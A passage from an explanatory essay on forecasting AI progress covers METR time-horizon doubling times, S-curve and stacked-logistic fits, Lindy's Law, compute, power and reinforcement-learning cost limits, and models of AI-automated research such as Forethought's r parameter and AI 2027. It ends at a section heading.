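Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. If that continued, progress on real work would follow a slower curve. The evidence is thin because it covers four months at one company and because Naam compares the internal figures with horizons estimated from ECI scores.

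### The pace of the ECI

Ho and colleagues estimated that the index rose by 0.55 of their original units a year over the long run, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is roughly 13 points a year on today's ECI scale, with a range of 11 to 16, when converted using the two models that fix the scale.

They also tested a forecast from a difficult starting date, the beginning of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models. A straight line fitted then would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. When they let the line bend, it fitted best with the bend in April 2024, and was 1.95 times as steep afterwards.

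That bend is weak evidence of an acceleration. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, it usually detected a doubling of speed within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of cases with no acceleration. Even if it detected every real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only about 2.6 (1 divided by 0.38). The change in the real data fell just short of the twofold threshold for an alarm. METR's horizons and Epoch AI's later comparison strengthen the case because they also suggest an acceleration, though the benchmarks cover some of the same subjects.

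The November 2026 releases provide a newer test. Before them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* of November 11 then put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. GPT-6.2 Astra followed within days, and these two models now top the index.

For example, a line that starts at GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 and rises 14 points a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the pace since September 2024, reaches 167.5 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 was 6.5 points above that line, or about five and a half months ahead. The miss would be large if the scores were exact, but the newsletter also gave the older GPT-6 Astra 169 instead of 166, probably because the scores shift as new results come in. If the same revision also raised Fable 5.2's score by 3 points, it would account for nearly half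 the gap.

The mix of benchmarks also matters. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, a difference about as large as Fable 5.2's lead over the trend. Two strong releases in one month are a reason to refit the curves, but they aren't enough to tell a one-off rise from a steeper slope, or to show equal gains on everyday work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

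Forecasters have the same difficulty with Anthropic's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress there has roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports the range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that it also fits a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope only 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against this combination. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

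### How METR's doubling time changed

METR's headline doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four and then to 3.6. METR changed the period, the tasks and the models between these estimates, so the fall does not by itself show that the trend keeps accelerating.

The original estimate, from March 2025, covered models from 2019 onward. In January 2026 METR published doubling times for different periods, using both the original tasks and its enlarged suite:

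| Models included | Original 170 tasks | Enlarged suite of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 196 days (6.4 months) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (5.4 months) | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (3.6 months) | 89 days (2.9 months) |

The long-run figure didn't change, partly because METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The four-month figure comes from starting in 2023 and using the enlarged task suite. On the original tasks, moving the start from 2019 to 2023 raises growth from 1.9 doublings a year to 2.2. Switching to the enlarged suite raises it to 2.8, so the tasks account for more of the difference than the period does. The confidence intervals for the two doubling times since 2023 overlap, at 129 to 211 days on the original tasks and 107 to 161 days on the enlarged suite.

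METR moved its tests to new software at the same time. On the original tasks, the new software lowered o3's horizon from 94 to 78 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes. METR attributes only a small share of the overall revision to the software change. In March 2026, it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had affected its measurements.

The choice of period had caused similar confusion before. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 135 days for 2025 up to August, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Someone could have quoted any of the three as the current trend.

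For the 3.6-month figure of November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues tested newer models on a different suite with much longer tasks. Faisal reports that most of the human times in that suite are estimates. The figure looks like a further acceleration compared with the 4.3 months measured since 2023, but a slowdown compared with the 2.9 months measured since 2024. A forecaster would need to run the same models on both suites and fit the same period to find out which is right. The figures all indicate that growth since 2024 has been much faster than the old seven-month pace.

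### A worked example

METR's best horizon rose from about 1 hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. That is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. METR's regression gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

The simple calculation uses only two models, so an error in either directly affects the result. METR's January 2026 confidence interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind the one-hour figure, runs from 32 to 106 minutes. If the end point stays at exactly 27 hours, starting at 32 minutes gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, and starting at 106 minutes gives 5.1 months. A regression also uses the models in between, so the starting value has less influence. METR's pace implies a 47-fold rise over 20 months, so a line ending at 27 hours would have to start at about 34 minutes, just inside the interval.

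The 20 months are the time between two METR publications, while a regression uses the models' release dates. The one-hour figure also comes from an older set of tasks than the 27-hour figure, which may explain part of the difference between them.

A single data point can matter a lot. In early 2026, METR's estimated time horizons were 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 121 for o3 (April), 214 for GPT-5 (August), 320 for Claude Opus 4.5 (November) and about 720 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the first four estimates has a doubling time of 4.0 months and predicts about 9 hours for Opus 4.6, compared with the measured value of about 12 hours.

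The prediction was reasonable, but the test was easy to pass. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings. Adding that one uncertain estimate to the fit shortens the doubling time from 4.0 months to 3.6. Using only the first and last of the five models gives 3.2 months.

The five-model line, extended to November 2026, reaches nearly 70 hours, far above the 27 that METR measured. Growth may have slowed after February, or the new tasks may give lower horizons than the old ones. METR's 3.6-month doubling time makes a sharp slowdown unlikely, so the new tasks are probably the larger cause. The 27 hours measured on the new suite is therefore a better starting point for a forecast than a line extended from the old one. Over the next year, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to about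 196 (roughly five working weeks) if it doubled every 4.2 months, or to about 272 (roughly seven working weeks) if it doubled every 3.6 months.

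## Predicting when growth will level off

Those forecasts of 196 and 272 hours assume that growth continues for another year. It can't continue forever, so a forecast for 2030 depends on when growth will slow and where it will stop. Sometimes the limit is known, as with a benchmark score that can't rise above 100%, and the forecaster only has to estimate when the curve will get close to it. In other cases, growth has already slowed enough to estimate the limit from the data. When neither applies, curve-fitting can't locate the limit, and the forecaster has to work out what will cause the slowdown.

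Time horizons have no built-in maximum, so a curve can show where they will level off only if their growth has begun to slow. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that this slowdown may already have begun.

### An S-curve for the time horizon

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took 15 record-setting models from METR's original data, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They fitted the formula

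$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

where $h$ is the time horizon, $d$ is the release date, $\gamma$ is the ceiling, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ set the steepness and timing of the rise. The best fit had its inflection on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. METR had also tried an S-curve, but had placed the inflection far in the future.

Ge and colleagues aim to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, because a curve that levels off also fits the data. They call continued exponential growth plausible and don't present their own curve as a rigorous forecast. They also ask researchers to check, as new models arrive, which curves have given the most accurate predictions. The later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, the position paper mentioned earlier, has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but keeps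 the same aim and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### The ceiling it implies

Ge and colleagues don't state a ceiling, but their inflection date implies one, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's horizons as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, from April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, from July. Linear interpolation gives a horizon of about 1 hour 43 minutes on the inflection date, 6 June, which implies a ceiling of about 3.4 hours.

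The fitted curve must pass close to those points. Its mean squared error is 27.37, which must be in squared minutes given its size, so the total squared error over 15 models is about 411. Even if a single model accounted for all of that error, the curve would miss its point by only about 20 minutes. The curve is therefore no higher than 2 hours 10 minutes at Grok 4's release, and the ceiling is at most 4 hours 20 minutes.

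One model had already passed that level. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, but the model is not on the paper's list. The podcast episode AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes. Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. Its 95% interval is very wide, but even the lower bound of 5.3 hours is above the ceiling. By November the best public models had reached 27 hours, eight times the central estimate of the ceiling.

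These figures aren't all on the same scale, because the enlarged suite METR (2026) introduced in January raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives 5.3 hours, which is still less than half of Opus 4.6's estimate and a fifth of the November figure. Results on individual tasks, which don't depend on a fitted curve, also indicate that the ceiling was too low. According to Cotra, METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

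Cotra also gives a reason to doubt that a ceiling in hours exists. A one-hour task such as fixing a bug is hard to divide, but people usually split a month-long project into pieces and work on them in parallel. AI systems that could reliably do 80-hour tasks and coordinate with each other might therefore make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

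### Why the fit found an early ceiling

Ge and colleagues chose the curve that minimised the squared error in the horizon rather than in its logarithm. This gives the latest models most of the influence. Suppose a curve predicts 7 minutes for a model measured at 3.5 minutes, and 151 minutes for one measured at 137. The first prediction is wrong by a factor of two and the second by 10%, yet the squared errors are about 12 and 196, so the second counts 16 times as much. With logarithms, the first would count about 50 times as much as the second.

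A fit in hours thus depends mostly on the models released since late 2024. The early models, whose horizons were seconds or minutes, could barely affect it even though they cover most of the seven years. Over the short period since late 2024, the horizon rose in a nearly straight line, which is also the shape of the middle of a logistic curve.

Logarithms suit these data better because the measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, runs from about half the central estimate to almost twice it. But a fit on logarithms gives a lot of influence to GPT-2, which is far from the other models in both date and horizon. It also treats every doubling as equally large, although Nguyen and Fithian found that some doublings of human time barely make tasks harder for AI.

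A related problem is that the paper's comparison of curves is partly a comparison of fitting methods. The S-curve has a mean squared error of 27 and METR's exponential has one of 340, but only the S-curve was chosen to make that error small. METR minimised the error in logarithms. An S-curve with a very high ceiling is also practically an exponential, so by any single criterion the best S-curve will fit past data at least as well as the best exponential. Another of the paper's models multiplies two exponential components and includes METR's curve as a special case, so it should fit at least as well as METR's curve. Its error is 2,875 because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the results on individual tasks instead of the horizons. They acknowledge that the comparison is not fair.

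S-curve forecasts also often mistakenly place the inflection close to the present. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve as new cases came in. The estimated inflection kept moving later with the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. Oil forecasters have had similar trouble. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later forecasters said a peak was imminent. Production was still growing in 2021, although oil is finite and forecasters had plenty of data.

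### Stacked S-curves

Ge and colleagues also propose a second model, in which AI capability is the product of two S-curves:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

$b$ is the ability of the base model, which comes from its size, data and ordinary training. $r$ is what reasoning training adds, and it is zero for models without reasoning. The two parts multiply because reasoning amplifies what the base model can already do. In the fitted model, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning reaches its inflection point on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

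A theorem in the paper describes what happens when many S-curves multiply. It takes $k$ logistic curves with inflections spaced $\alpha$ apart:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \alpha \ge 2$$

Up to time 0, every curve grows like $e^x$, so the product grows like $e^{kx}$. As each curve flattens, the product's exponential growth rate falls by about 1, from $k$ at time 0 towards zero around the last inflection at $k\alpha$. Between these times, the product is roughly $\exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right)$. After the last inflection, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can at most quadruple.

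With three curves spaced 4 apart, for example, the inflections come at times 4, 8 and 12:

| Time | Curves before their inflection | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.98 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 14 | 0 | 0.12 | 5.7 |

The product grows quickly for a long time, but its doubling time lengthens at every stage. METR's doubling time has instead shortened, from about seven months to less than four. This is because all the curves in the theorem grow from the beginning, while real technologies arrive at different times. Reasoning, for example, began adding to METR's trend only when developers started training models to do it.

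Suppose each new technology eventually multiplies the horizon by 10, and a new one arrives every year. The horizon then grows tenfold a year on average, and faster if new technologies arrive more often. If they stop arriving, the horizon can rise only until the existing technologies have had their full effect.

The two-curve forecast was also too low. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 and doubling every 196 days, METR's old trend reaches about 7 hours in early July 2026, or about 11 hours on the scale of the enlarged suite. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. The paper treats base ability as having plateaued, and the reasoning part can grow by less than a factor of two after its inflection, so the overall ceiling is around 15 hours, or 23 on the enlarged suite. Kinniment and colleagues report 27 hours for November, which is above that ceiling, but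 not by enough to rule out the model on its own, since the tasks had changed again. Their doubling time of 3.6 months is stronger evidence against a plateau beginning in the summer.

Neither inflection date had much support in the data. The date for base ability falls a month after the last non-reasoning model, not counting Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can work with or without reasoning. The date for reasoning falls more than six months after the last model of any kind.

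The failure of these forecasts does not refute the general idea behind them. If every method eventually stops producing gains, continued growth requires new methods, each about as powerful as those before. Ge and colleagues interpret METR's exponential as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep arriving, and they leave experts in the field to judge whether another one as large as reasoning is likely. That depends on how often such breakthroughs have happened and where they came from, which we can't determine by fitting a curve to 15 time horizons.

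### Solar power, birth rates and aircraft

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander replied to the paper in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. The essay cites earlier forecasts that announced the end of a trend too soon. The *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly showed the growth of solar power levelling off, but each time the growth continued. The United Nations also predicted, in country after country, that the fall in birth rates would soon slow, but it continued at the same pace. Birth rates may have stopped falling in South Korea in 2025, but they were still falling in Colombia and Chile.

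These cases show that capable institutions can make the same mistake for years, but Alexander picked them as famous failures, so we can't use them to estimate how common the mistake is. A fair test would collect many forecasts of a slowdown, including those forgotten because growth slowed as predicted, and count how many were right.

Airspeed records show that a trend can outlast several technologies and still end. Propeller aircraft improved until they neared their limits, then jets took over, and later designs went faster still. A forecaster who treated the limit of propellers as the limit of airspeed would have badly underestimated later aircraft. But the record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because no country or company wanted to pay for the next technology. Similarly, a series of inventions cut the price of nails by more than 90%, but nails have not become much cheaper to make since the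 middle of the twentieth century.

### A rule for complete ignorance

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. If nobody understands the trend, Alexander proposes using Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. The AI trend was seven years old, counting from 2019, so Alexander calculates a 22% chance that it would end within two more years.

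The calculation assumes that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. Let $T$ be the trend's age and $L$ its eventual total length. The fraction $T/L$ is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend ends within $t$ more years if $L$ is less than $T + t$, or equivalently if $T/L$ is greater than $T/(T+t)$. The chance of that is

$$1 - \frac{T}{T+t} = 1 - \frac{7}{9} \approx 22\%$$

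The formula also gives an even chance that the trend ends within another seven years. Seven years is therefore the median, though Alexander calls it the average. The mean is infinite because the formula allows for a few extremely long-lived trends. A related formula, which squares the fraction, has a mean of seven more years and gives a chance of $1 - (7/9)^2$, or 40%, that the trend ends within two years. Alexander mentions that the 22% depends on assuming a Pareto distribution and admits he doesn't know what that means for AI.

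The choice of starting date has an even larger effect. The table applies the original formula to three possible starting dates, as of May 2026:

| Start of the trend | Age | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it ends within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when deep learning took off | 14 years | 13% | 42% |
| 2019, when METR's data begin | 7 years | 22% | 59% |
| September 2024, with the first reasoning models | 1 year 8 months | 55% | 86% |

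Alexander's wording supports the last row, because he counts the time since the trend last changed shape, and Epoch AI's tests suggest that it changed shape when reasoning models appeared.

The rule gives the chance that the trend "ends" by changing in any way, including by speeding up, as it did in 2024, or by settling into slower exponential growth. The chance of levelling off must therefore be lower than 22% if the other assumptions hold.

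Those assumptions are doubtful for AI. People tend to analyse a trend when it is doing something striking, which may not be a typical moment. The rule also ignores what forecasters know about the cost of continuing. At the recent 5-fold annual growth, the computing power used for training would multiply by about 78,000 in seven more years. The rule assumes this growth would be no harder to achieve than that of the previous seven years.

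### Limits on money, chips and power

A forecaster can learn more from limits on inputs than from a fitted ceiling, because the forecaster can see how much further growth would cost. The clearest limit is on spending. If Anthropic's annual spending on computing and infrastructure kept growing at its recent pace for five more years, it would reach about $41 trillion, around a third of world economic output, so the growth rate will almost certainly fall before then.

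AI progress would continue even if training budgets stopped growing. Better hardware alone would still increase compute by about half each year, and better algorithms would add to this. If Anson Ho's best guess of a 10-fold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency is right, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year instead of 50-fold.

If the time horizon keeps its present relationship to effective compute, that change would lengthen its doubling time from 3.6 months to about 5.2. With an efficiency gain of only 2-fold, the low end of Ho's range, the doubling time would be about 7.5 months. The slowdown could be even greater, because Gundlach and colleagues found that many efficiency gains depend on growth in compute. These figures are illustrations, but they show why a limit on spending may lead to slower exponential growth rather than a plateau.

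Chips and electricity set similar limits. xAI trained Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, on about 200,000 chips. A run a thousand times larger on the same hardware would need 200 million. If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, they would draw 280 gigawatts, more than half of average US electricity demand. At 5-fold annual growth, a run of that size would happen in late 2029. If the energy efficiency of chips improved as fast as their price-performance, by 49% a year, the run would need about 50 gigawatts, still about a tenth of US demand. Training for longer would reduce this further. Building the power stations, data centres and grid connections might take too long for growth to continue at this rate.

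### Data and the cost of reinforcement learning

The supply of human writing also grows far more slowly than training compute. Developers have partly got around this by generating data and by using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its attempts at problems. Alexander notes that researchers keep finding ways past these limits, but that nobody knows how long this can continue. Reinforcement learning needs a supply of suitable problems, and Newsroom America reports that it is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Growth could therefore level off in some kinds of work while continuing in others.

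Reinforcement learning also had a cost advantage that could not last. Developers started with very little of it, so they could increase it enormously without adding much to the total cost of training. The next table shows how that changes as reinforcement learning grows relative to pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text:

| Reinforcement learning compared with pre-training | Total compute (pre-training = 1) | Effect on the total of another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning |
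|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | Rises by 9% |
| 10% | 1.1 | Rises by 82% |
| Equal | 2 | Rises 5.5-fold |
| 10 times as much | 11 | Rises 9.2-fold |

At Grok 4's launch, xAI showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. Other developers were probably not far behind. Once reinforcement learning uses most of the total compute, its share can grow little further, so its compute can grow only about as fast as the total. It also needs large increases in compute to keep improving results. On OpenAI's original chart for o1, a hundredfold increase raised accuracy on a mathematics contest from about 33% to 66%.

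By late 2025, this arithmetic was a good reason to expect progress to slow within about a year. But growth in METR's horizons did not slow in 2026, and the ECI reached new highs in November, though Naam's figures from inside OpenAI may indicate slower growth on real work. Developers may have found more efficient ways to use reinforcement learning, or may have let models use more computation on each answer, which also improves results but makes each use more expensive. Companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell how much each contributed.

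The arithmetic was sound, but it applied to only one way to improve models. Forecasting a slowdown in overall progress also requires assuming that developers won't find a good enough replacement in time. Forecasters can estimate the cost of the next tenfold increase in training much more reliably than the chance of such a replacement, so they should give each its own probability.

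## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

How quickly developers replace exhausted methods depends partly on how much research they can do, and AI now does some of that research. Some forecasters model this feedback with equations and derive a curve of AI progress from them, instead of choosing the curve that best fits past results. In these models, progress can speed up, stay steady or slow down, depending on how quickly new improvements get harder to find.

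### How difficulty decides the shape

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the simplest version in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine AI that can do all of AI research and hold computing power constant, so further progress has to come from software, meaning algorithms, training methods and data. Software counts as having doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research.

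Suppose the chips run one AI system, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months the chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the four systems then running need four and a half months. Progress slows down because the number of papers needed triples each time, while the number of systems only doubles.

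If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two systems finish it in a month and a half. If the work grows by half with each doubling while the workforce doubles, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. The times for all the doublings add up to eight months, so the formula reaches infinity after eight months.

The parameter $r$ captures this balance. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input (all the research done so far) doubles. If $S$ is the level of software and $R$ is cumulative research, then $S \propto R^r$, and the length of each doubling follows in three steps:

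1. For $S$ to double, $R$ must grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$.
2. Each doubling therefore needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the one before.
3. The AI workforce has meanwhile doubled, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}/2 = 2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before.

At $r = 1$ every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. Doublings get shorter when $r$ is above 1 and longer when it is below 1. In the earlier equation, where the speed of growth is proportional to $y^p$, $r$ determines the exponent through $p = 2 - 1/r$. Software therefore grows linearly at $r = 0.5$ and tends to infinity at a finite date whenever $r$ is above 1.

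Growth can stay fast for a while even as it slows. Forethought considers a case where software takes one month to double the first time. With $r = 0.7$, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in 10 months. That may be similar to a year of progress from all sources at the present rate. With $r = 3$, the same five doublings take about 73 days.

Progress could start fast because AIs that do research are easy to copy. The chips that train a frontier model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Forethought estimates that software efficiency currently doubles about every six months and guesses that full automation might cut this to one or two months. But the first AI able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of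 only a few thousand experts until efficiency improved.

### Fast growth that stops

No real technology improves forever, so the useful question about $r > 1$ is how much happens before something stops it. For illustration, suppose the first doubling takes three months, $r$ is 2, and progress stops at a limit after ten doublings, when software is 1,024 times better. Each doubling takes $2^{-1/2}$, or 71%, as long as the one before, so the total is

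$$3 \times \frac{1 - 0.707^{10}}{1 - 0.707} \approx 9.9 \text{ months}$$

At $r = 1$ the same gain takes 30 months. At $r = 2$ the tenth doubling takes four days. Without a limit, the formula would reach infinity after 10.2 months, about ten days after that doubling. Growth can therefore look almost the same whether or not it is about to stop.

A sudden stop is unrealistic, because improvements would probably get harder to find as the limit came closer. Suppose $r$ is 2 between the first and second doublings and falls by 0.2 with each doubling, reaching 0.4 between the ninth and tenth. Applying the formula with each value of $r$ gives the middle column below.

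| Software gain | Months if $r$ stays at 2 | Months if $r$ falls from 2 to 0.4 | Months if $r$ stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 8-fold | 6.6 | 6.7 | 9 |
| 32-fold | 8.4 | 8.9 | 15 |
| 128-fold | 9.3 | 10.6 | 21 |
| 512-fold | 9.8 | 13.3 | 27 |
| 1,024-fold | 9.9 | 18.0 | 30 |

The falling $r$ nearly doubles the total time, but almost all of the delay comes near the end. The two columns differ by about two weeks over the first five doublings, a 32-fold gain. With falling $r$, the sixth and seventh doublings are the fastest, at just under four weeks each, and the last takes nearly five months.

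A 1,024-fold gain in software would equal about 21 months of recent progress if effective compute has recently grown 50-fold a year, as Anson Ho's best guess for algorithms implies. Ho's 80% interval gives a range of 15 months to three years. On the central guess, the ten-month burst would average about twice the recent pace, although its last weeks would be far faster. Whether it would count as an "intelligence explosion" depends on how many doublings are available, which $r$ does not measure.

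### Estimates of r

Forecasters can estimate $r$ before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. In image recognition, efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Using the number of researchers as its measure of effort, Epoch AI estimated an $r$ of 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought also reports Epoch AI's central estimates for four other fields. The last two columns of the table are illustrative and again assume a first doubling of three months and no limit before the thousandfold gain.

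| Field | Estimated $r$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 | 74 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 | 23 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 | 14 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 0.77 | 12 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | 0.61 | 8 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, and preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested that the value for language models is at least as high as for image recognition. Eth and Davidson conclude from this that the feedback would probably be strong enough for progress to speed up. But for image recognition alone, the time for a thousandfold gain ranges from nine months to over six years.

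The estimates also measure something slightly different from what the model requires. The image recognition figure is for the compute needed to train a system, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run it. Forethought replies that developers can use more efficient training to build larger and more capable models, which would raise $r$. Counting researchers also leaves out changes in their quality and equipment, and accounting for these could lower $r$.

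### Does computing power hold research back?

Chips are the most important equipment because researchers need them to test ideas. An automated workforce that doubles every few weeks would soon run short of them. The simple model leaves out this constraint, since it assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as much research.

A common alternative is the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists use for production with several inputs. If labour and computing power matter equally, research output is proportional to $\sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{compute}}$. Doubling labour while compute stays fixed raises output by only 41%, and each software doubling takes $2^{1/r - 1/2}$ times as long as the last. Under this formula, growth speeds up only if $r$ is above 2. If $r$ is 1.4, the image-recognition estimate, each doubling takes 16% longer than the one before, and the illustrative thousandfold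 gain takes 64 months instead of 14.

The estimate of 1.4 may be too high for this purpose. Past researchers had more computing power each year, so counting only people attributes to them any progress that came from the extra computing power.

Forethought's main reply is that better software lets researchers run each experiment with less computation. If each software doubling halves the computation an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, research output doubles after all, and the threshold returns to 1. This works for experiments that researchers can do on small models. It fails if they have to test ideas near the scale of the best current systems, because fixed chips allow only a fixed number of such tests. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that many algorithms show their full advantage only at large scale is a reason to worry that they do. Whether Forethought's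 reply holds therefore depends on how well small experiments predict large ones, which outsiders can't easily check.

Labour and compute may also be harder to substitute for each other than the Cobb-Douglas formula assumes. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up, making the researchers infinitely fast would only double the project's speed.

Training time is another obstacle. A discovery helps the AI workforce only once developers have built it into a model, and training a new model can take months. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to shorten training runs too. Still, a doubling that required a full training run seems unlikely to take only four days, as in the example.

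Davidson had already built a larger model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023. In it, AI takes over research and other work task by task while spending on chips continues to rise. The model measures the speed of "takeoff" as the time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of it. Davidson's median estimate was about three years. The model's forecasts depend on the accuracy of its parameters. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that some key parameters were far off, and that correcting them without changing the equations moves the median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

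### AI 2027 and its shrinking doubling times

Davidson's model influenced *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of this kind. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published this scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI, supported by a model of when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The model used two methods. One extended the trend in METR's time horizon to the required level. The other estimated when AI would master a benchmark of AI research tasks, then added time for the gaps between the benchmark and real work.

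The time-horizon method allows the horizon's growth to accelerate in two ways. AI could speed up research, as in Forethought's model. The horizon could also grow superexponentially without that help, with each doubling taking less progress in effective compute than the one before. The method gives this second possibility a 45% weight.

This second assumption has a large effect. Suppose the first doubling of the horizon takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 45 months. Going from one hour to 1,024 hours takes 29 months, and starting from one minute instead adds only seven or eight more. With a constant doubling time, the same increases would take 45 and 72 months. Once a forecaster assumes enough shrinkage in the doubling time, the current horizon, which METR measures, has little effect on the forecast.

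In June 2025, the blogger titotal criticised the model for putting too much weight on superexponential growth without a strong theoretical reason or enough data. titotal also argued that many other curves fit the same history and lead to very different dates. When titotal ran the model backwards, it gave implausible past rates of AI research speed-up and matched METR's earlier horizons poorly. titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on the model.

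The authors traced most of the trouble with the backward test to a bug in their code. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Fixing the errors titotal found moved the median date by about nine months. Addressing all the problems the two had raised, plus some smaller ones, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. After the fix, the superexponential version matched past horizons much better. The authors admit this was luck, because they hadn't tried the test before publishing.

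They continued to defend superexponential growth and decided that 45% had been too low. They argue that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and that the horizon can reach infinity at a finite level of effective compute only if its growth is superexponential. They also think that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning, breaking up work and noticing mistakes. An AI that has these skills for a one-year project should need little more for a two-year project.

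One commenter pointed out a gap in the argument from infinity. METR measures whether an AI finishes a task, not whether it does better than a person would. An AI that beat every human at thousand-year projects might still fail most of them, in which case its measured horizon would be finite.

Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, thought it unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a superexponential fit to METR's measurements, leaving aside any speed-up from AI doing research. He had also doubted that general skills let people do projects of any length. One of the forecast's authors mostly agreed that the past data showed little, and replied that the case for the superexponential assumption rested on the conceptual arguments, especially the one about general skills.

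Growth in METR's time horizons later sped up, but in Epoch AI's tests, two straight lines explained the change as well as a steepening curve did. The shrinking doubling times in *AI 2027* rest on a theory about long tasks, so forecasters who don't find that theory convincing have little reason to adopt them.

### The AI Futures Model

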